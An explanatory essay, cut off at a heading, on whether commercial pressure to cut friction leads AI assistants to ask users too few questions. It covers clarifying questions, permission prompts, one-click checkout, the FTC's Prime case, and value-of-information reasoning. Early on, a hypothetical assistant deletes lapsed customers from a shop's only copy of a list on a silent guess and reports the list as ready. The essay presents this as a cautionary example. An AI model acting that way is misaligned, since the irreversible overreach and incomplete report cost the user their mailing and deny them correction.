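# Commercial pressure to reduce friction and the elicitation of what users want from AI assistants

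## What are friction and elicitation, and why might they conflict?

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who write or speak to it in ordinary language. The companies that sell assistants want them to be quick and easy to use, and one way to do this is to have them ask fewer questions. An assistant that does not ask has to guess whatever the user left out. Online selling, decision theory, the training of language models and the study of how people work with software are all relevant to whether the commercial interest in speed makes assistants worse at finding out what people want.

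Suppose that on a Friday afternoon the manager of a small shop gives an assistant access to the shop's files and asks it to clean up the customer list before Monday's mailing. Cleaning up could mean merging duplicate entries, correcting misspelt towns, dropping addresses where post was returned, or removing everyone who has bought nothing for two years. The assistant could change the shop's only copy of the list or make a new one. The manager has not mentioned what the mailing is for.

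One assistant asks whether customers who have stopped buying should stay on the list. The manager can answer in a few seconds if still at the desk. Otherwise, no work gets done until somebody looks at the screen.

Another assistant merges the duplicates, removes the dead addresses, keeps the lapsed customers, saves the result as a new file and reports each of these choices. The manager can overrule any of them, as long as they read the report before Monday.

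A third deletes the lapsed customers from the original file and reports that the list is ready. Monday's mailing is an offer to win back people who stopped buying, so the list is now missing the people who should receive it. The guess was still reasonable, and for an ordinary catalogue it might have been the best service of the three.

### What the request leaves open

*Friction* is any effort, delay or decision a person faces before getting a result from a product. *Elicitation* is finding out what a person wants by asking, offering choices or observing. More elicitation need not mean more friction. An assistant that opens a shop's earlier mailings and sees that lapsed customers get their own offer every autumn has learned something about what the shop's manager wants without taking up any of the manager's time. The two conflict when only the manager knows the answer and the assistant has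 to interrupt to get it.

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open a detail that would change what counts as a good result. Whether lapsed customers stay on the list is such a detail, but the order of the columns probably isn't. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete tasks, also distinguishes missing information from ambiguous information, and gaps in the goal (what counts as clean) from gaps in the constraints (whether the original file may be changed).

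*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people often omit what seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. The manager knows what Monday's mailing is, and so does everyone else in the shop. Greater skill does not supply the missing information, because the assistant may already be able to carry out every reading.

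*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what users leave out of their questions. It draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long answer with citations. It compares the first and last wordings of questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the last version contained information absent from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is small, and the method cannot separate what the researchers knew but left out from what they worked out only by reading a disappointing answer. A clarifying question at the start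 would have recovered only what they already knew.

An assistant that encounters such a gap can ask the user a *clarifying question*, before or during the work, to settle what the request means. It can make a *stated assumption*, a guess it reports so that the user can correct it. Or it can make a *silent assumption*, a guess it acts on without telling the user.

Stating an assumption is much more useful before the assistant acts on it than afterward, when it only tells the user what was done. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave, has an example in which a user asks for a business trip to London. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists what it is about to do, including a presumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and waits for corrections before booking anything.

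Silent assumptions are hard to catch because the result can look sound, as in the shop, where every row left on the list is correct. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave both versions to three agents. The answers to the incomplete questions met the original need less well, but they contained no more invented material than the answers to the complete ones. The agents often failed to recognise that anything was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking.

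### Four kinds of friction

Discussions of friction in AI products tend to lump together waiting, form filling, permission prompts and clarifying questions, but what a company loses by removing one of these is quite different from what it loses by removing another.

Making users wait gives an assistant no information about them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in January 2026 the company shortened one model's thinking time after observing that users prefer faster responses. The shorter wait may lower the quality of the answer, but it doesn't reduce what users tell the model.

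A form collects facts that a company needs to finish a transaction, such as a delivery address or a card number. The company decides on the fields before the customer arrives. Online sellers cut fields hoping to raise *conversion*, the share of visitors or users who complete the step the company wants, such as a purchase. Remembering a shoe buyer's address saves them some typing and doesn't affect which shoes they choose.

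An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a payment account. A *permission prompt* is an agent's request that the user approve an action it has already chosen. In the shop, the agent might ask the manager for permission to change the customer file. The manager wants the file changed and clicks yes, but the prompt didn't show which customers would be removed.

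This is roughly how such prompts fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105. Automatic approval accounts for 80 reports; some users switch it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

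Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user intended, and should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the user may object to one command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's brief.

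Approving an action and explaining a request can overlap. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues decided partly by asking whether an action fitted the task, so a prompt about deleting 900 customers might well make the manager stop and explain what the mailing is for. But this elicitation would depend on luck, because the agent has already chosen an interpretation of the request by then, and the manager has to notice the mistake unaided.

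Of the four, only a clarifying question has the purpose of revealing what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how mixed the interruptions from a single product can be. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used Claude to sort the reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work, in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
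|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Offering a choice is also elicitation, so close to half of these stops had something to do with what the user wanted. A product team that tracked only the total number of stops could cut it by a tenth by removing either requests for approval or questions about vague requests. Users seem to distinguish between approving each step and having a say in the direction of the work. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often to redirect the work, in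 about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

### From a company's interest to a user's loss

A company's preference for fewer interruptions could affect an assistant's behaviour in several ways. Designers decide when the product may stop and wait for a reply. The company also writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and can use it to tell the model to do the task without stopping to ask. Developers also train models on *preference data*, records of which of two or more answers people or models judged better. If the judges prefer a finished list to a question about the list, training makes the model more likely to produce a finished list.

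The claim that commercial pressure damages elicitation is a chain of four links:

1. Companies gain when their assistants ask fewer questions.
2. That gain shapes how companies design, instruct or train the assistants.
3. The assistants therefore ask less than they should.
4. Users lose by it.

Any link can fail while the other three hold, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for all four. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it promised users "what you asked for with less back and forth", so at least one large company treats fewer exchanges as a selling point. It is less clear whether fewer questions bring in money, since a shop that has lost its win-back mailing may cancel its subscription. The slogan also doesn't show that the model asks too little. According to the same announcement, the model can show a plan at the start so that the user can change its course, which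 is elicitation without an extra exchange.

A company might also stand to gain from reducing friction but keep that incentive from influencing the product. The 2025 *Model Spec* forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. But the rule does not bind the people who choose between versions of a model, and the stated intention does not specify how the company measures benefit. An assistant may also ask too little for reasons unrelated to money. Wen and colleagues point out that developers typically train and test deep research agents on fully specified questions, which give the agents no reason to ask for clarification.

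Saying that assistants ask "less than they should" requires a standard. Roughly, a question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve the result by enough to justify the trouble of asking. The number of questions an assistant asks doesn't show whether it meets this standard, because it may ask only a few useful questions or many unnecessary ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching agents when to ask, compared several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. It measured how often each method asked about the vague ones, and how accurately each judged, across both kinds, whether a question was necessary. Methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in accuracy.

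Users may lose nothing when an assistant guesses instead of asking. The guess may be right, or the user may see at a glance that it is wrong and correct it in one line, which is no more work than answering a question. A wrong guess does much more harm if it leads the assistant to delete records from the only copy of a list just before a deadline. How common such cases are would have to be measured.

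### The case for fewer questions

Most people who ask an assistant for something small just want it done. If someone asks for a list in alphabetical order and the assistant asks whether to start from A, it has failed to understand a plain request. An experienced colleague would not ask which file holds the customer records. On this view, a needless question is itself a failure of elicitation, and companies discourage questions because they are listening to users who dislike them. OpenAI took a similar position in the 2025 *Model Spec*, writing that the assistant should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, "avoiding unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions".

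*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks with missing details. Before starting work, an agent could question a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers brought in irrelevant or unusable information. Simulated users do not get tired or annoyed, so these results do not include the effect of extra questions on a real person's patience. A model trained to ask only about relevant things that a user could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

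The argument is strongest where the assistant's guess is probably right and easy to undo, but it does not justify guessing in general. OpenAI itself later warned that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's, in a passage from the October 2026 revision quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In practice, the two sides disagree about whether a company can tell a question it was right to drop from one the user needed. Companies usually rely on *proxy measures*, which are things they can count, such as completed tasks, used in place of things they can't, such as whether the user wanted the result. The assistant that deleted the lapsed customers finished its task in one turn with no interruptions, and the company's records would look the same if the mailing had been a catalogue. *AM-Bench* illustrates how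 little a count of completed tasks may capture. It estimated how results would change if agents received the information they asked for. When the missing information concerned the goal, completion would rise by 15.4 percentage points. When it concerned a constraint, compliance with the constraints would rise by 4.5 points, but completion by only 1.2.

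## What happens when online sellers remove steps?

Online sellers have treated a completed purchase as a sign of success for much longer than AI companies have counted completed tasks. They also record what customers do afterward, including how much they later spend and what they return. These records give some idea of how much a company gains by removing a step, and whether its customers gain too.

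### One-click buying

In an ordinary online checkout, a customer puts items in a cart, confirms an address and a payment method, and places the order. In 1997 Amazon introduced a button that did all this in one click, using details the customer had stored earlier. *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Unal and Park, 2023), the most detailed study of such a button, followed customers of an online retailer over 35 months. Customers who registered for one-click buying spent 28.5% more on average over the next 15 months, according to Cornell University's account of the research, *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* (Lee, 2023). They ordered 43% more often and bought 36% more items.

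Unal worked for Amazon when the paper came out, but the retailer in the study was a different company. A working paper with the same main finding (Unal and Park, 2020) came out while Unal was still a doctoral student at Cornell.

The retailer in the working paper is an unnamed company in Asia that sells shoes, clothes and other goods in shops and online. It launched the button on 1 January 2017 and announced it to online customers by mass email. Customers chose whether to register, which makes the effect hard to measure, because people who shop a lot have the most to gain from a faster checkout. The 977 registered customers in the sample had spent $14.98 a month in the year before they registered, while the 17,229 unregistered customers had spent $6.21. Comparing the two groups' spending after the launch would wrongly attribute this existing gap to the button.

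Unal and Park first estimated how likely each customer was to register, using past purchases, returns, website visits, taste for variety, age, gender and region. They then paired registered customers with unregistered ones who had been about equally likely to register, which produced 801 pairs. Finally, they compared how much each group's monthly spending had changed:

| Average monthly spending | Year before | Year after | Change |
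|---|---|---|---|
| Registered customers | $11.61 | $17.32 | +$5.71 |
| Matched customers who did not register | $11.17 | $12.50 | +$1.33 |

The registered customers' monthly spending rose $4.38 more than their matches' did. A machine-learning method that estimates a separate effect for each customer gave an average of $3.48, which is about 30% of these customers' earlier spending and close to the published figure. The working paper's headline figure is only 17.4%, probably because it comes from a logarithmic scale that shrinks percentage changes for people who buy nothing in many months.

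Matching can only correct for differences that the retailer recorded, so Unal and Park also compared customers who registered between January and May with customers who registered in August or September, using the period before the later group had the button. Everyone in this comparison eventually registered, and the early group's spending still rose by 28.4% over three months, compared with 29.7% for the same period in the main analysis. Unal and Park also calculated that an unrecorded influence would have to raise the odds of registering by about 80% to cancel out the result.

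These checks don't fully deal with the timing of registration. A parent whose children have just outgrown their clothes might register in March because of the shopping ahead, and would have spent more that spring anyway. Timing is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since leaving out the month of registration barely changed the estimate and the increase lasted all year. But Unal and Park acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias, because customers chose whether to register, and they studied only one retailer.

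Moderate, occasional buyers increased their spending the most. The heaviest spenders may already have been near their limit, and the lightest may not have wanted much more however easy ordering was. In the working paper, younger customers responded more strongly than older ones, and people who liked trying new products responded less. The effect also ranged from 3%, which could be due to chance, to 23.4% across product types, which the paper identifies only by number.

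Registered customers used the button for just 51% of their later orders. They also visited the website more often and bought from a wider range of categories, so the clicks saved at checkout explain only part of the extra spending. Unal and Park think the easier checkout made people more interested in the whole site. Spending in the retailer's physical shops did not fall. Some of the extra money may have come from competitors with slower checkouts, in which case customers may have changed where they shopped more than how much they bought.

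### Slow pages

Waiting for a page to load is another kind of friction, and customers do not choose whether they get a fast or slow page. *Need for Speed*, by Santiago Gallino, Nil Karacaoglu and Antonio Moreno, combined retailers' sales data with precise measurements of page load times, relying mainly on everyday variations in speed that the retailers did not control. Gallino told Knowledge at Wharton that when a site is 10% slower, sales fall by 4.2% and conversion by 2%. An average page takes around three seconds to load, so the extra wait is about a third of a second.

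Customers were most sensitive to delays at the checkout. Gallino attributes this to people being more patient while they are learning about a product than when they are ready to pay. Customers also became less sensitive to delays as pages got slower.

Sellers have a very strong commercial reason to remove this sort of friction, and there are few good arguments against doing so, because a customer staring at a blank page learns nothing about the product.

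### Whether buyers get what they want

If a shorter checkout produces more purchases, some customers may be getting what they wanted with less trouble, and some may be buying things before they have had time to realise they don't want them. Returns help distinguish these cases, though people often keep things they regret buying because sending them back is a nuisance.

Unal and Park used returns to look for impulse buying. In the working paper, the number of products returned rose by 1.4% after registration and the share of purchases returned rose by 0.8%. They considered this limited evidence of impulse buying because purchases had risen much more. But these percentages come from the same logarithmic scale as the 17.4%. On that scale, orders rose by 5.1%, while the actual increase was about 40%, or 0.14 orders a month on an earlier average of 0.35. The actual increase in returns could therefore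 be much larger than 1.4%, but the paper does not report it in plain numbers.

Extra steps may also help people keep track of their money. Unal and Park cite an experiment by Dutta, Jarvenpaa and Tomak in which people who paid in one step remembered their past spending less well than people who paid in several.

Low-stock notices, which also hurry customers, provide stronger evidence that sales can rise without customers being more satisfied. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* studied a website that sold discounted brands for short periods and displayed the remaining stock only when five or fewer units were left. The study covered 190,696 products and compared those that reached this threshold with similar products that did not. Once the notice appeared, hourly sales rose by 13.6%, but the return rate rose by 17.0%. The retailer's overall return rate was just over 5%, so this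 amounts to roughly one more return for every hundred sales.

Most customers kept what they bought, and some may have been glad of the warning. But the purchases made under pressure were, on average, a worse match for what people wanted. A return wiped out the whole margin on a sale, but hourly sales were still 12.5% higher after subtracting every returned item, so a retailer that looked only at its profits would have kept the notices.

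An extra step can also benefit both the seller and the shopper. For *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail*, Gallino and Moreno (2018) ran randomised experiments with a virtual fitting room, a tool that shows how a garment would look on a particular customer. Only randomly chosen shoppers could use the tool, so differences in who likes such tools cannot explain the results. *The Value of Certainty*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that the experiments took place at a large Latin American clothing retailer and that shoppers had to enter their measurements before the tool could build a figure for them.

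Conversion and order value rose even though shoppers had to make the effort of entering their measurements, and the costs of handling returns fell. According to the summary by Ferguson, Shang and Galbreth (2018), the tool made a given item about 5% less likely to be returned and reduced the practice of ordering several sizes to try on at home by at least 25%. Gallino told Tuck that the benefit from fewer returns was at least as large as the benefit from higher sales.

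The tool was optional, so the experiments don't show what would happen if every shopper had to enter measurements before buying. They also can't separate the value of giving the information from the value of seeing the picture. But they show that a company can profit from asking customers for more information when the answers help them choose.

### When a measure rises because the service gets worse

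Large websites test changes by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. They have good reason not to rely on their designers' intuition. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they were meant to improve. When a site uses a test to choose which version to keep, though, its choice depends heavily on what it measures.

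Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because these had become more useful relative to the poor results. Both figures mattered to Bing's executives, whose long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

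To explain what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the number of users in each group is fixed in advance, so only sessions per user and searches per session can change. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More searches per session usually means people are struggling to find something.

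Suppose a person uses Bing ten times a month and makes two searches each time, or 20 in total. If worse results push this up to 2.2 searches each time, the total rises to 22, an increase of 10%. If the person later gets fed up and uses Bing only eight times a month, the total drops to 17.6. If an experiment ends before that drop, the worse results will look like a success.

A fall in searches per session is not always an improvement, because people may have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing searches per session only if people complete what they came to do, and completion is much harder to measure. They made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged its experiments.

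Amazon had a similar experience with pop-up advertisements, according to Linden (2012), who had worked there. The advertisements won their tests because they brought in more money at first. They stayed up for months until the company could show that they were making customers less happy and reducing revenue in the long run. So Amazon corrected the mistake out of self-interest, but only after it had measured the slower effect.

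### Easy to join, hard to leave

Sellers want to remove the steps between a customer and a payment, but they may gain by adding steps elsewhere. The best-documented example is the case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought against Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other services.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleges that people could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, often while they were trying to pay for something else. Clicking a large orange button that offered free two-day shipping on a page shown during the purchase started a membership. The link to decline was much less noticeable. Members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. A button labelled "End Membership" only led to the start of this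 process, which Amazon called "Iliad" and kept largely unchanged from 2016 until April 2023.

Cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad was in place, according to internal documents obtained by the news site Insider and described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. That figure does not separate members who accepted a better offer along the way from members who gave up.

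The allegations about joining are more relevant to elicitation. According to the complaint, Amazon knew that some people were signing up by accident, and its staff proposed changes that would have made the offer clearer. Amazon rejected "clarifying" the process in an internal memorandum because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. At a meeting in June 2019, an executive allegedly told staff to leave the problem alone unless they could fix it without losing subscribers. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers, including those who had joined by mistake.

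Amazon disputed the FTC's complaint but agreed in September 2025 to settle for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, a clear statement of its terms, and a way to cancel that is as easy to reach as the way to join. Amazon maintained that it had "always followed the law" (TheWrap, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*) and said that the settlement only required it to keep its existing processes (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*). The FTC (2026) announced additional payments to customers in September. A revised order has raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 (Lake, *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*).

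If the FTC's account is right, Amazon knew that a clearer question would get more accurate answers and avoided asking it because the inaccurate answers made money. That would be direct evidence that a commercial interest shaped a product at customers' expense. But it concerns only one subscription, from a seller that benefits when people misunderstand what they are agreeing to. The maker of an AI assistant does not obviously benefit when the assistant misunderstands its user.

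### From checkouts to assistants

Customers at a checkout have already chosen an item and seen its price, so the steps that one-click buying removes don't affect which item they receive. An assistant asked to clean up a shop's customer list is at a much earlier stage. The answer to its question about lapsed customers determines which list the manager gets, so skipping the question is more like letting the retailer choose the item. The 28.5% increase in spending is therefore weak evidence that a company would gain by removing clarifying questions, and no evidence that users would.

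With one-click buying, too, customers still had to give their address and payment details, but only once, when they registered. The retailer could reuse these details because people rarely move house between orders. Similarly, an assistant could remember that a manager always wants changes saved to a new file. Remembering whether lapsed customers belong on the list would be riskier, since that depends on the mailing.

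The virtual fitting room is a closer counterpart to a clarifying question. Shoppers gave information that only they had, which helped them buy clothes they wanted to keep. But they could ignore the tool and still buy the dress, and those who used it saw the result immediately. A clarifying question may stop all work until the user replies, and the user has to trust that the answer will make a difference. An assistant can come closer to the fitting room by making the question optional and continuing with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

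Gallino's finding suggests that people are more patient while they are still working out what they want, so a question at the start of a task should annoy them less than one that arrives when they expect to be finished. This is only a guess, because the study measured reactions to slow pages, which offer nothing in return for the wait. Studies of search engines that ask users questions test the idea more directly.

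The number of exchanges in a conversation with an assistant is as ambiguous as the number of searches in a Bing session. A short conversation may mean that the assistant understood the request at once, or that the user gave up and did the work themselves. The Bing case also shows that a misread metric can favor too much friction, the opposite of what critics of frictionless design worry about. A company that counted messages as a sign of interest would have a reason to make its assistant ask too many questions.

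Counting how often users come back would catch some of these mistakes, as it did at Bing, as long as users can tell when they have been served poorly. A customer who orders the wrong size finds out when they try it on, and the retailer finds out when the customer sends it back. But the shop's manager may see only that few people replied to Monday's mailing, and conclude that the offer wasn't good enough. Neither the manager nor the company that sells the assistant would have reason to connect the low response rate with a question the assistant didn't ask.

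## When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose the assistant working on the shop's customer list thinks it should keep the lapsed customers but isn't sure. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, offers a way to work out whether it should check with the manager. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong
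- *L*, the user's loss if the assistant acts on a wrong guess
- *a*, the chance that asking prevents an error the assistant would otherwise have made
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay

If the assistant guesses, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c for certain, and some errors still happen because the answer is vague or the question was about the wrong detail. The expected loss is then c + (1 − a) × p × L. Asking is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

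a × p × L > c

Suppose the manager would need 60 minutes to repair a wrong list and one minute to answer a question. The assistant has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, and an answer would prevent nine in ten of those errors. If the assistant guesses, the manager will spend an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on repairs. If it asks, the answer and any repairs will take an average of 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2 minutes.

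With these figures, the assistant should be more than 98% sure of its guess before it goes ahead without asking. But if the manager could fix a wrong guess in half a minute, the question would save only about five seconds and wouldn't be worth the minute it takes. Asking would also be a bad idea if the manager had already left for the weekend and the assistant could do nothing until it got a reply, because c would then include a missed mailing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes a similar trade-off in words.

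### The value of information

The quantity a × p × L is a simple case of the *value of information*, which is how much a decision improves, on average, when the person making it learns something first. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces ways of measuring it to Schlaifer (1959), Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), and Howard (1967). Howard's measure is the most someone should pay for the information.

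*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version to agents built on language models. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the action with the best average result. Before deciding whether to ask a question, it revises the probabilities for each possible answer and finds the best action again. The value of the question is the average result after an answer minus the average result of acting now, and the agent asks the question if that value exceeds the cost.

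Under this rule, an answer that couldn't change the decision has no value, however much the agent would learn from it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) show this for medical tests in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. In their model, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds C / (C + B), where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. A test is worthless if the probability would stay on the same side of that threshold whatever the result.

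The same is true of the customer list. If wrongly removing lapsed customers does nine times as much harm as rightly removing them does good, the assistant should remove them only if it is at least 90% sure that the manager wants this. A question that would move that probability from 20% to either 5% or 70% is useless, because the assistant would keep the customers either way.

Some methods ignore this and value questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model by rewarding questions whose answers raised the probability the model gave to the user's true goal. This raised agents' success rate on simulated retail and airline tasks by 3.7% on average, with only 0.3 extra steps. But the reward doesn't depend directly on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

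*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, using two versions of the same method. The first valued a question by how much it was expected to improve the final answer, and the second by how much it reduced uncertainty. With a small language model, the first version reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The second asked up to nine and never reached 0.54. The answers were about equally good, so the main benefit of valuing questions by their effect on the answer was that users had fewer of them to answer.

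### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, read each email a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

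The value of each choice depends on whether the person wanted help. These values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented:

| LookOut's choice | Person wanted help | Person did not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If there is a 50% chance that the person wants help, doing nothing is worth 0.65 on average, asking 0.75 and acting 0.6, so LookOut should ask. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that LookOut should do nothing below about 38%, ask between 38% and 71%, and act above 71%.

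Horvitz pointed out that the values depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task. If the value of showing an unwanted window falls from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should be 78% sure the user wants help before acting. A person in a hurry loses more when help they wanted doesn't come. If the value of doing nothing when the user wants help falls from 0.3 to 0, LookOut should start asking when it is 27% sure.

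Doing nothing is a sensible option for a program that offers help uninvited, but not for an assistant that has received a request. The only threshold that matters for the assistant is the one between asking and acting, which is 98% in the shop example.

LookOut's design also made questions and wrong guesses less disruptive. If the user ignored a question, it went away after a while. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. Users could set the two thresholds or enter their own values for the outcomes, so the program could account for how much they minded being interrupted.

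### Choosing between several questions

An assistant can usually ask about several things. A simple procedure is to ask the question whose value most exceeds its cost, take the answer into account, and repeat until no question is worth its cost. Dong and colleagues tested this on two guessing games in which every question cost the same. Identifying an animal earned 1 point, while diagnosing a disease from real conversations between doctors and patients earned 10. The agent kept asking for longer when more was at stake. When they fixed the number of questions in advance, scores rose over the first few questions and then fell as the extra questions cost more than they were worth.

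This procedure can stop too early, because some questions are useful only in combination. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) has an example we can adapt to the shop. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want the lapsed customers kept or removed. The right choice earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 3, and leaving the decision to the manager earns 0. The assistant can get two separate hints, each with a 3/4 chance of pointing to the right choice.

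Following one hint scores 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as leaving the decision alone. With two hints, the assistant can decide when they agree and leave the decision alone when they don't. Both hints are right 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time, so the average score is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. An assistant that considered the hints one at a time would see no benefit in getting either.

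Checking every possible sequence of questions would take far too long, so Heckerman and colleagues suggest a shortcut for when no single question is worth asking by itself. It ranks the questions, then tests the best two together, the best three, and so on. Considering questions together may not matter much in practice. They cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which considering tests one at a time did little harm to the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. An assistant can also put related questions in one message, which interrupts the user only once.

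### When the user can undo a guess

A wrong guess wastes less time if the user can easily correct it. Suppose the assistant saves the cleaned list as a new file and reports that it kept the lapsed customers. If that was wrong, the manager can correct it in two minutes, but the mistake still wastes 60 minutes if the manager doesn't notice it.

If the manager misses one mistake in ten, the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 minutes. Asking then saves 0.9 × 0.2 × 7.8 = 1.4 minutes, barely more than the minute it takes. If the manager misses only one in twenty, asking saves less than a minute, and guessing is better. So a stated assumption can replace a question if the user reliably reads the report, but not if the action can't be undone, however soon the user notices the mistake.

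Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method counts what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. They tested several methods, with and without letting simulated users correct answers. When users could make corrections, the new method needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, with similar accuracy. The other methods did not take advantage of the corrections and asked more questions than they had without them.

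In a long task, a guess can become harder to undo as more work depends on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the value of a late question. If 40% of the agent's actions so far depend on the missing detail, asking now is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. The limit assumes that the agent can't reverse any of those actions, but in the paper's experiments, supplying a missing goal helped little after the first tenth of the work. The assistant in the shop could safely merge duplicate entries first, as long as it asked about lapsed customers before deleting any customers.

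### What the assistant may not know

The assistant has to estimate p itself. If it doesn't notice that the request has more than one meaning, it will treat p as zero and won't ask, however large the possible loss. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested often failed to notice missing details. Noticing the ambiguity but misjudging p is less serious. In the shop example, an assistant that put p at 2% instead of 20% would still ask.

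Models' probability estimates can be inaccurate enough to matter. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. In one set of tests with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the agent scored 5.01 when each question deducted 0.05 points, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative method. When the deduction was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would have averaged at least zero, because it could also have chosen not to ask. This one probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

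Letting a model think for longer does not solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason without their method, it asked very few questions. They concluded that it used the time to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

They also prove that free information can never make the expected result worse for an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore an unhelpful answer. But the proof assumes that the assistant interprets every answer correctly, so it doesn't cover the programming agents in *Asking What Matters*, which irrelevant answers sometimes misled.

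Users may not know the answer either. The manager might not have thought about lapsed customers until a list of 4,000 names appeared on the screen. If asking in advance prevented a 12-minute error only one time in twenty, it would save an average of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes to ask. Showing users a draft might be a better way to find out what they want, provided that the assistant can produce one without doing anything irreversible.

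The research on corrections supports this idea only indirectly. Its simulated users had fixed intentions and only had to recognise whether an answer matched them. Real people may work out what they want while reading a draft, or accept a choice in it that they would have rejected if the assistant had asked.

### The same question from the company's side

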